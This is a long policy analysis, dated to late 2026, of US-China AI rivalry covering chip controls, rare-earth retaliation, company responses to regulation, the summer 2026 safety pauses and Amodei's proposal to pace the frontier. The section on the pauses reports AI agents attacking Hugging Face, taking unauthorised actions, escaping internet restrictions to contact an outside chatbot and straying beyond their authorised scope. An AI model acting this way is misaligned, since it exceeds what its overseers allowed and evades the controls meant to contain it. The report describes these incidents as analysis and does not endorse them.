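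The history of DeepSeek's methods weakens the argument that scarcity produced them. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) points out that Google used a mixture of experts in its GShard translation system in 2020, and that the French company Mistral released a language model that used one in January 2024. Neither company faced American chip controls. A young company would also have wanted cheap training even if it could buy H100s. DeepSeek's work on communication between chips is a better example of induced innovation, because it dealt with the part of the H800 that Nvidia had slowed down to satisfy American rules.

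Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and gives it 139.3 points on its index of general capability. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, took 4.9 × 10²⁴ and scores 139.6. By this rough comparison, OpenAI, which has far more chips, reached similar efficiency seven months later. Efficiency therefore did not remain a Chinese advantage, although the comparison doesn't show that OpenAI would have got there alone, since by then it could read DeepSeek's papers as well as learn from its own larger models. If both sides adopt a method that triples what each chip can do, the side with ten times the chips still has ten times the effective computing power.

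The main argument that the controls limit the scale of Chinese AI is the gap in computing. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI together, according to Epoch AI. This is partly because American companies can raise more money. But DeepSeek ran short of computing even though it used it efficiently, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not funding.

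The controls probably helped Chinese hardware more than Chinese algorithms. Huawei launched its first Ascend training processor in 2019, and China had already subsidised chipmaking for years, so both efforts predate the 2022 rules. But large customers had preferred Nvidia. Restrictions from both governments pushed them towards Huawei, and these customers' engineers then began fixing the software faults that had kept others away.

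### What patent studies can add

*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) uses patent applications to look for effects of American technology restrictions on innovation. It compares applications before and after the restrictions, in restricted and unrestricted fields, and across patent offices. Comparing offices helps to separate the effect of the restrictions from changes that affected every country. In the restricted fields, Chinese applications in the United States fell by 9 to 40 per cent relative to those at the European Patent Office and the World Intellectual Property Organization, depending on the calculation. Applications to those other offices fell too. The study suggests that losing part of the American market gave Chinese companies less reason to innovate for customers abroad.

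That is evidence against a general burst of innovation, but the evidence is limited because companies patent abroad to protect their sales there. A company that expects no American customers may stop filing American patents while inventing as much as before for customers at home.

*The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) looks at patents filed in China, which avoids this problem. Earlier work relied on patents that cited American research, but the records with such citations covered only 1 per cent of Chinese patents. This study matched scientific phrases in all 6.7 million invention patents produced in China with the papers they probably came from, then calculated each country's share. It concludes that Chinese innovation has become more self-reliant, so restrictions on access to American science may impede it less. The same does not hold for chips, because a company that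 no longer relies on American papers may still need a processor that nobody in China can make.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

Another way to judge the controls is to measure how far Chinese models trail American ones. Epoch AI does this by finding when an American model first matched a later Chinese model's score. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, scores 144.6, and OpenAI's o3 reached 146.8 in April, between seven and eight months earlier. NDTV reported a separate estimate, based on cyber tasks, by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models.

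| Estimate | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Chinese open-weight models and earlier closed frontier models, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | The same comparison for most of 2025 | About 6 to 10 months |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | V4-Pro and the best closed models on reasoning tests | About 3 to 6 months |

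Epoch AI also finds that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This comparison groups models by how they were released, not by country, and some open-weight models are American.

Differences of a month or two between these figures mean little. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for V3.2 runs from 141.0 to 147.2, which is about three months of progress at the recent pace. Developers can also train towards well-known tests, so a model may do worse on new tasks than its scores suggest. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, its published scores looked close to those of American models released only one to seven weeks earlier. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 rejects the conclusion that Kimi K3 had caught up, arguing in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that one must first ask what each test measures.

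Even an exact measurement of the gap would not show what the controls achieved, because nobody knows what the gap would have been without them. A steady seven-month gap could mean that the controls had no effect, or that they held China back while better algorithms, rented chips and distillation made up the difference. The UK institute's finding that the gap narrowed is just as ambiguous, because Chinese companies were renting more Nvidia chips abroad at the time.

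The difference in ability can also grow while the gap in months stays constant. According to scaling01, the length of software task that the best models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model seven months ahead can handle tasks 3.4 times as long as its rival can. If doubling took seven months, the same lead would mean tasks only twice as long. The gap in months also measures only the difference between each side's best model, not how many copies each side can run.

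If DeepSeek trained V5 entirely on Ascend chips, the result would be better evidence than these averages. Staying within six months of the frontier would show that Chinese chips are good enough for at least one leading developer. A longer delay would be harder to interpret, because DeepSeek would be changing its chips while the US was restricting the rentals and distillation that might have helped it keep up.

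## China's use of mineral exports against chip controls

While Chinese companies evaded the chip controls or learned to manage with fewer chips, China's government looked for ways to get the United States to relax them. It could not retaliate with chip controls of its own, because American AI developers do not depend on Chinese chips, but it could restrict exports of minerals that American factories need. This is retaliation by linkage, in which a state responds to a restriction in one area by causing harm in another, either to get the restriction lifted or to discourage new ones.

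Linkage works best when a state controls most of the supply of something cheap and essential. Rare earths, a group of 17 metals, fit that description. Permanent magnets account for about 95 per cent of rare earth use by value, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures in Hindustan Times' *China’s lead in critical minerals*. Magnets make up a small part of the price of a car, but most electric cars cannot run without them. China loses little revenue by withholding them, while a car maker may have to stop production.

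### From the gallium ban to the Busan truce

On 2 December 2024, the United States announced new controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory. China retaliated the next day with a notice, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024). Its first clause bans exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users or for military purposes. The second bans most exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to any American buyer, and tightens checks on graphite. The notice also makes people in other countries liable if they pass such goods from China on to Americans.

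The ban had little visible effect on American policy. Six weeks later the Biden administration issued its worldwide AI Diffusion Rule, and in April 2025 the Trump administration restricted the H20. Some buyers also got round the ban. Reuters reported in July 2025 that American imports of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico had jumped, suggesting that Chinese antimony was arriving through third countries, much as Nvidia chips reached China through Malaysia.

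China's rare-earth controls had far more effect. In April 2025, after President Trump announced global tariffs, China began requiring a licence for each export of seven rare earths. Shipments fell sharply, and some car makers in the United States and Europe cut production or briefly closed plants. China was retaliating against tariffs, but the US government made concessions on technology. In July it lifted recent limits on selling chip-design software to China and let Nvidia resume H20 sales there. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the H20 decision to the supply of rare-earth magnets.

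In late September 2025, Washington extended its export restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms. In October, China added five more rare earths to its controls, along with processing technology, industrial diamonds, and some battery and graphite materials. It also claimed authority over foreign products containing Chinese rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that the United States had long used the same method for semiconductors.

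Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. Trump cut overall tariffs on Chinese goods from 57 to 47 per cent, and China promised to buy soybeans and keep supplying rare earths, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Chine : Washington met en garde ses entreprises contre des risques « accrus »* (2026). China paused its October controls for a year, and in return the United States paused its rule on the affiliates of blacklisted firms, according to Newspim (2026), a South Korean news agency. In November, China also suspended the second clause of the 2024 notice.

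### What China suspended and what it kept

| Chinese measure | Introduced | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on dual-use exports to American military users or for military purposes | December 2024 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States, with stricter graphite checks | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | April 2025 | In force |
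| Controls on five more rare earths, processing technology and foreign products containing Chinese rare earths | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

Chinese exporters still need ordinary licences for the suspended items, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA (2026). China can therefore reduce supply without announcing anything, by approving licences slowly. Dysprosium and terbium are especially useful for this because high-performance magnets in missiles and electric vehicles need them.

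American officials believe that China has held back supplies. In September 2026 they said it had met only about two thirds of its rare-earth commitments, according to Newspim. China denies this. The Busan agreement set no quantities, so neither side can prove its case. The think tank CSIS found that American rare-earth imports were still nearly 75 per cent below their level before the restrictions, according to Newsroom America's *CSIS* (2026).

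Magnet shipments to the United States have fallen less. China sent 512 tonnes in August, 13 per cent less than a year earlier, according to customs figures in MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026). But *US-China-Handelsfrieden* (2026) reports that China exported a record 41,892 tonnes of magnets in total from January to August, and that only 9.6 per cent went to the United States, the lowest share in the series. American buyers may have found other suppliers or bought finished motors from abroad, so the low share does not prove that China was withholding magnets.

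### Why the threat weakens with use

China's share of world supply varies widely between minerals. The figures below come from the US Geological Survey and the IEA, as reported by Hindustan Times and by The Straits Times in *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

| Material and stage | China's share of world supply | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Primary gallium | 99% | 2025 |
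| Sintered rare-earth magnets | 94% | 2024 |
| Rare-earth refining | 85% | 2025 |
| Natural graphite | About 80% | 2025 |
| Rare-earth mining | About 70% | 2025 |
| Antimony mining | 36% | 2025 |

A high market share makes a threat credible only while buyers have no other supplier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manufacturer has three months' stock of magnets and that a new plant outside China would take three years to open. If China cuts off supply now, the manufacturer faces 33 months of shortage. If China threatens a cut-off but waits a year, construction can start immediately and the manufacturer can increase its stock to six months, which reduces the shortage to 18 months. Buyers have little reason to pay for stockpiles or new plants until a seller threatens to use its monopoly.

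In 2010, China restricted rare-earth exports to Japan during a dispute over islands. Japan then financed a supplier in Australia and eventually reduced China's share of its rare-earth imports from roughly 90 per cent to about 60 per cent. But the high prices that had encouraged new mines did not last, and Molycorp, the main American producer, went bankrupt in 2015. A dominant seller can therefore recover some of its power by resuming cheap exports, unless governments support its competitors through years of ample supply.

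The search for other suppliers has resumed since 2025. China's share of rare-earth refining has fallen from 90 per cent in 2023 as plants opened in the United States and Malaysia. If it kept falling by 2.5 points a year, it would take another 14 years to drop to 50 per cent. Trump's prediction in November 2026 that the United States would catch up within ten months looks very optimistic. His administration has signed more than 40 agreements on critical minerals, but most are not legally binding, Gracelin Baskaran of CSIS told S&P Global.

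From 1 January 2027, American law will bar the Pentagon from buying Chinese rare-earth magnets, which should guarantee new producers some customers. RealClearDefense's *Congress Must Keep China Out of Our Defense Supply Chains* (2026), an opinion piece in favour of the ban, accuses defence companies of spending years lobbying for delay instead of investing in new supply. China may also be trying to slow the search for other suppliers. According to Sky News Arabia (2026), American agencies warned on 30 November that recent Chinese regulations could put companies at risk if they diversify their suppliers or comply with American export controls. China's Commerce Ministry replied that the regulations were not aimed at any country.

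### Whether the threat restrained Washington

Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Business Times, describes a tacit bargain after Busan in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept exporting minerals. This account fits Washington's decisions in the following year to consider licences for the H200 and to put off blacklisting DeepSeek and restricting rented computing. But Nvidia's lobbying and Trump's wish to sell chips could also explain much of this.

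The truce was already under strain by June 2026, when China protested against an American move to close "loopholes" in the chip rules (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026). After Washington expanded a blacklist of Chinese companies, China restricted exports to ten American firms and limited 46 firms' access to government contracts, according to Seth's *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?* (2026). Even so, the two governments agreed in September to extend the truce by two months.

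On 9 November, China extended the pause on its October 2025 rare-earth controls to 10 January. A week later, Washington issued its rule on rented chips. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures "if the US persists", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China could have retaliated by letting its suspension of the gallium ban expire on 27 November, but on 24 November the ministry extended the suspension for two months.

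Deterrence appears to have failed. Washington went ahead with the rule despite the risk to its mineral supply, and China did not carry out its threat. American officials may have thought they were keeping to the bargain. Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics notes that they presented the rule as closing loopholes, while China's government said it went against what the two presidents had agreed. The two sides had never defined what counted as a new restriction, just as the SALT I negotiators had never agreed on what counted as a heavy missile. Washington also believed that China was already failing to deliver what it had promised.

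Domestic politics also weakened the threat. The Republican defeat in the midterm elections and the scandal around Jensen Huang had strengthened officials who wanted tighter controls, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Even if a threat persuades the president, it may not stop the agencies that write the rules.

Beijing may instead be waiting to see how Washington enforces the rule. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, told Bloomberg that different American agencies had "different practices" and that China was being patient while Washington made up its mind. He said China's response would depend on the harm to Chinese companies. This explanation is plausible because data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February to obtain licences, so the full effect will not be clear before then.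 But both mineral suspensions end earlier, so Beijing would have to extend them again if it wanted to wait that long. Beijing may also lack a good way to retaliate and be describing its inaction as patience.

A third possibility is that both governments are saving their stronger measures. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing was treating the chip dispute separately from the truce and had kept a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington went further. Restoring the mineral bans now would encourage American buyers to find other suppliers and could bring back higher tariffs. Xi also wants stable relations before a leadership congress in 2027. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, said Beijing's best option was to work through Trump, whose administration was divided over the controls, according to a syndicated report on NDTV. The American rule still let Chinese companies rent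 chips inside the United States. Washington may have held back because it feared retaliation, but it may also have been considering the interests of American cloud companies.

These explanations can all be partly true. The threat did not prevent the November rule, but it may discourage a stricter one. The extension is weak evidence because China would probably have granted it whether it was confident or afraid of escalation. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thinks Beijing had probably planned the extension before Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, but may have announced it early as a signal to Trump. A better test will come if American officials refuse many of the new licences or cut off rentals inside the United States.

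Thomas Schelling thought that compelling a rival to reverse an action was usually harder than deterring the action in the first place. China, however, had more success with compelling. In 2025 it won concessions on technology when car plants were already short of magnets, but a year later the prospect of new shortages did not stop the rental rule. Leaders may find a future shortage easier to dismiss than a factory that has already closed. If Beijing draws that lesson, it may be quicker to cut supplies in the next dispute, even though that would speed up the search for alternatives.

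The truce came under further pressure after the extension. On 25 November, the United States proposed tariffs of 20 per cent on many Chinese goods, and the rate could rise to 40 per cent if talks fail, according to Fakti.bg's *New US Tariffs Threaten Truce with China* (2026). The tariffs could take effect in February or March. On 30 November, China announced that it would require export licences for some legged robots, their main components and software from 29 December. It is expected to add some AI and biotechnology products, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article on a German investment site. The article does not link the measures to the chip rule. The United States had already banned imports of foreign-made humanoid robots in July, so limits on components may matter more to American companies than limits on finished machines.

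Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, less than four weeks before the pause on the October 2025 rare-earth controls ends.

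## AI companies under rules and pauses that their competitors escape

A safety law or a voluntary pause holds back the developer that obeys it, unlike chip controls and mineral bans. Companies facing binding rules have mostly responded by complying formally, lobbying for weaker rules and keeping some products out of Europe. When OpenAI and Anthropic paused part of their work in the summer of 2026, their competitors kept releasing models, but the dates alone do not show that anyone exploited the pauses.

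### How companies respond to binding rules

The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A month earlier, the European Commission published a code of practice that developers can sign to show how they will comply. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

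Meta must still comply with the law after refusing the code, but it has to show compliance in some other way. The Commission warned that companies outside the code could expect more requests for information. Refusing gave Meta some freedom over how to comply but exposed it to more legal risk. Its main American competitors could also have refused the code, but did not.

Companies have also withheld products. In July 2024 Meta said it would keep its next models that handle images as well as text out of the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Apple delayed its AI features there the same year, as Google had done with its Bard chatbot in 2023. These well-documented delays are weak evidence of the AI Act's effects, because its duties for general-purpose models had not yet begun. The main obstacle was privacy law for Meta and Google and competition law for Apple. Some of the delays were also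 short. Bard reached the EU in July 2023, months after its US launch, and Apple's features arrived in April 2025.

Some companies respond less visibly, by writing a separate document for the regulator. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the duties that depend on legal compute thresholds. When OpenAI published it, the company explained that its own decisions would still be based on its older Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. The two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) likewise leaves the requirements of California's frontier AI law to separate compliance documents.

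In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi takes this as proof that Anthropic will, if necessary, write one document for the law and another "for real". A more innocent explanation is that a legal definition has to be precise enough to enforce, and a company may want to revise its own policy without risking a breach of the law. Either way, a regulator who checks only the legal document may miss the one the company uses to decide whether to release a model.

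Companies also lobby, and they often argue that restrictions would make them less competitive. In 2023 Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha warned that strict rules on general-purpose models would leave Europe behind, and the French and German governments supported them. In California, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take safety precautions. OpenAI argued that the bill could drive companies out of the state, and the governor vetoed it in September 2024. A year later California passed a law that mainly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

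Developers under the same rules lobby in different directions. Anthropic supported the 2025 law, while that year the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to spend against strict state rules. Anthropic later gave $20 million to an opposing group. Threats to leave have so far led to little action. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May 2023 that the company might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he withdrew the threat within days.

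Developers are predicted to keep models under compute thresholds deliberately, but none has yet been shown to do so. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, which brings extra duties on testing and security. California's threshold is 10²⁶. DeepSeek's V4-Pro shows how hard it would be to prove intent. On DeepSeek's published figures, the model's main training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, 3 per cent below the European threshold. But DeepSeek's shortage of chips could by itself explain why it stopped there, and the later stages of training may have pushed the total above the threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, so a developer that aimed just under it might gain nothing.

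Another prediction is that developers will keep their best models for internal use, because the European duties mostly begin when a developer puts a model on the market. California goes further and requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers already run models internally before releasing them, but they have good reasons unrelated to the law, such as testing. They also lose revenue when they hold back a finished model. The incentive to hold models back would be much stronger if a model were worth more to the company for doing research than as a product.

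### The pauses of July to September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI responded by suspending research-cluster work in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored some of this work fairly quickly under tighter controls. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

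By then OpenAI had a further reason for caution. On 7 August it announced that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI told the White House it would delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its models over cyber risks. The large training run restarted on 28 August, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Two days later the company began releasing Astra with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted.

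Anthropic disclosed its own pauses on 31 August. After its models took unauthorised actions in three incidents, it stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). For several weeks, it also suspended higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that most of this training had resumed but that some environments still needed manual review or better monitoring.

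OpenAI paused work again in late September after an agent in a training run got round its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, the company paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

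| Period in 2026 | What OpenAI and Anthropic held back | Releases in the same weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Late July to mid-August | Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models for two weeks; Anthropic's higher-risk training environments for several weeks | Meta's Muse Glimmer (10 August); xAI's Grok 4.6 (12 August) |
| Mid-August to early September | Astra's release; OpenAI's largest training run, until 28 August | DeepSeek's experimental V4 Flash (21 August); Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September); Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (2 September) |
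| Late September | Training and tool use of OpenAI's most capable models; GPT-6.1 Astra's planned release | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September); Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with limited access (30 September) |

Developers plan, train and test a model for months, so most of the releases in the right-hand column must have been in preparation before the pauses began. Their timing alone does not show that companies took advantage of the pauses. Some releases also came before competitors could have known about the pause. xAI released Grok 4.6 six days before OpenAI disclosed its two-week stop in training. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days after the September incident at OpenAI, and OpenAI made its new pause public only afterwards. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra and could have chosen the date with OpenAI's trouble in mind, though two days was too short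 to build the model.

Rivals are also likely to launch models during a pause by coincidence. With half a dozen developers each releasing a model every month or two, almost any pause of a few weeks will overlap with a launch. Better evidence that a rival exploited the pause would be internal messages about bringing a launch forward, a sudden cut in its safety testing, or a sales campaign aimed at the paused company's customers.

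Each company had just discovered dangerous behaviour by its own agents, which is enough to explain why it paused, so the overlap between their pauses does not show that they were cooperating. Anthropic's pauses were also limited enough that it released Fable 5.1 the day after disclosing them, since a company can suspend some training and still sell models it has already finished.

The two-week pause probably did little to weaken OpenAI's position. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every four months, a two-week halt to all of OpenAI's work would let a rival gain about 8 per cent in task length. OpenAI did not halt all its work, although its largest run was on hold for longer than two weeks. The new safeguards may matter more because they keep using computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference computing it covers.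 On a fixed budget, monitoring would take about a sixth of that computing, while a competitor that did not monitor its models could use all of it for research.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic once promised to hold back regardless of what its competitors did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy set out capability levels, the safeguards each required, and a commitment to pause. Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026.

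Anthropic's explanation is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry.

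Anthropic's current policy, in force since July, still promises delays, but only under conditions that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. If a single competitor finds a much better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic will try to match it but does not promise to wait.

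"Highly capable" roughly means that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that AI research by AI had helped to double the pace of progress. Neither promise to delay applies below that level, or in the most worrying case, in which a competitor is close behind and has poor safeguards. Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, and it did pause some work in the summer, though neither promise required it to.

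The standard of evidence also weakens the commitment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic had to match a competitor's safeguards only if it was 90 per cent sure of them, but public documents could make it only 70 per cent sure. It would then have no duty to match them, even if the competitor was being careful. If the competitor had the same policy and as little evidence about Anthropic, both companies could be free to race even though both wanted to hold back.

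OpenAI's safeguards, by contrast, remain in force unless a competitor's conduct gives the company a reason to change them. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time.

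These conditions make it harder for OpenAI to use a rival as an excuse, but the condition on overall risk is weaker than it looks. Once somebody has released a dangerous system, a second one usually adds less danger than the first. OpenAI could therefore lower its requirements and still judge that it had barely changed the overall risk, and a third company could do the same for the same reason. In the summer of 2026, however, OpenAI tightened its requirements. It also announced that it would revise the framework, so the 2025 wording may not last.

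Both policies give companies a reason to watch one another. OpenAI's clause depends on what a competitor releases, which anyone can observe, but Anthropic's promises depend on what competitors are developing and how well they control it, which outsiders mostly cannot see.

### Amodei's proposal to slow down together

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a way round this problem on 12 September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because agents in the Hugging Face attack had acted together against targets that nobody had given them. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions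 of dollars of damage.

Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can study these problems directly. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but he did not ask companies to stop training.

His plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each company, with access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, both in training and in finished models. Anthropic committed to this at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. They would need government support because competition law restricts such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with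 authoritarian ones. The evaluators would supply the evidence that promises like Anthropic's require, at least at companies that let them in.

Amodei does not want China to overtake the United States in the meantime. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports limits on selling AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stronger protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four possible levels of agreement with Beijing, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

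The columnist in The New Indian Express objects that Amodei wants the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The columnist cites a model of a two-player race in which the leader pauses and the trailing side sprints to overtake it. In that model, the trailing side stops sprinting when its fear of a catastrophe grows, but cutting its chip supply does not deter it. The objection is fair about the trailing side's motives, but chip controls could still slow a sprint that they do not discourage, and Amodei's plan needs them only to buy time.

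China might also slow down without agreeing to anything. AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier* argues that American limits would slow Chinese developers, partly because they would have less capable American models to distill. The size of this effect depends on how much Chinese developers gain from distillation, which remains disputed.

The Chinese press took the proposal as an attack. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times called it an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Falcucci argued in a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, that Beijing was unlikely to negotiate after Amodei had described it as a "grave danger". As the security dilemma would predict, a slowdown paired with tighter chip controls can look to Beijing like a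 way to keep China behind, whatever Amodei intends.

Competitors in the United States were friendlier. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the proposal. Mark Zuckerberg implied on 15 September that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had voluntarily delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Meta's delay shows that a company can hold back without an agreement, but not that Meta would do so if it meant losing a decisive advantage.

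The Trump administration rejected slowing down AI development. President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead "nothing else would matter". A government that believes this faces a prisoner's dilemma. Yet on 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies providing for internal controls and outside auditors. The administration was willing to accept more checks on AI companies as long as they did not limit the pace of development.

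Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts the proposal because it came from Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf argues that such a company should not decide how fast its industry moves. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would tend to preserve the leader's position, and Amodei himself wrote that companies could coordinate "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But self-interest does not explain the replies very well, since Musk and Hassabis endorsed the proposal even though, in Alberto's view, their companies were behind OpenAI and Anthropic and would struggle to catch up.

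In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the proposal into an outline for American legislation. The legislation would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a slower pace at the frontier, and speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development entirely. Amodei also reported that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. thezvi welcomed this but wrote that the companies were not giving evaluators the full access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. If evaluators cannot see the most sensitive work, competitors will have less reason to trust the evaluators' reports.

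Amodei still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Only the first reason depends on rivals. thezvi therefore wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it.

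## Why AI capability is harder to measure than military forces

A government has to judge how advanced a rival's AI project is before responding to it. It could count a rival's warships or missiles, but for an AI model it has mainly test scores, which can change several-fold depending on how testers run and mark the test. Anthropic has to make a similar judgement, because its promise to delay a model depends on how close its competitors are.

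### What arms treaties counted

The Washington treaty limited warships by tonnage and gun calibre, and SALT I limited the number of missile launchers. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and each country estimated the size of the other's explosions from their seismic waves.

These figures were imperfect guides to power. Tonnage did not show how well a ship would survive an air attack, and in December 1941 Japanese aircraft sank the British battleship *Prince of Wales* and battlecruiser *Repulse* within a few hours. Launcher counts left out the number of warheads on each missile. Seismic estimates depended on geology. Rock at the main Soviet test site carried shock waves better than rock in Nevada, so formulas based on Nevada made Soviet tests look too large. The Reagan administration accused Moscow of probable violations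 partly because of such estimates. In 1988 each country let the other measure a test on its soil with instruments close to the explosion, so both could check the formulas.

Counts of military forces were still useful because both sides could measure the same object and get roughly the same answer. The answer also changed slowly, since ships and silos took years to build. Engineers could sometimes settle ambiguous cases by measurement. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The banned SS-20 looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25 but carried a different set of warheads, so inspectors told them apart with a neutron detector. Any trained expert could check the result. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no comparable way to detect harmful behaviour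 in advance, because research into the inner workings of neural networks does not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

### What changes with a model

A model's weights are a computer file, so a developer can copy a model in hours and run as many copies as its chips allow, whereas a navy that wanted a second battleship had to build one. Counting a rival's models would therefore reveal little about its AI capability.

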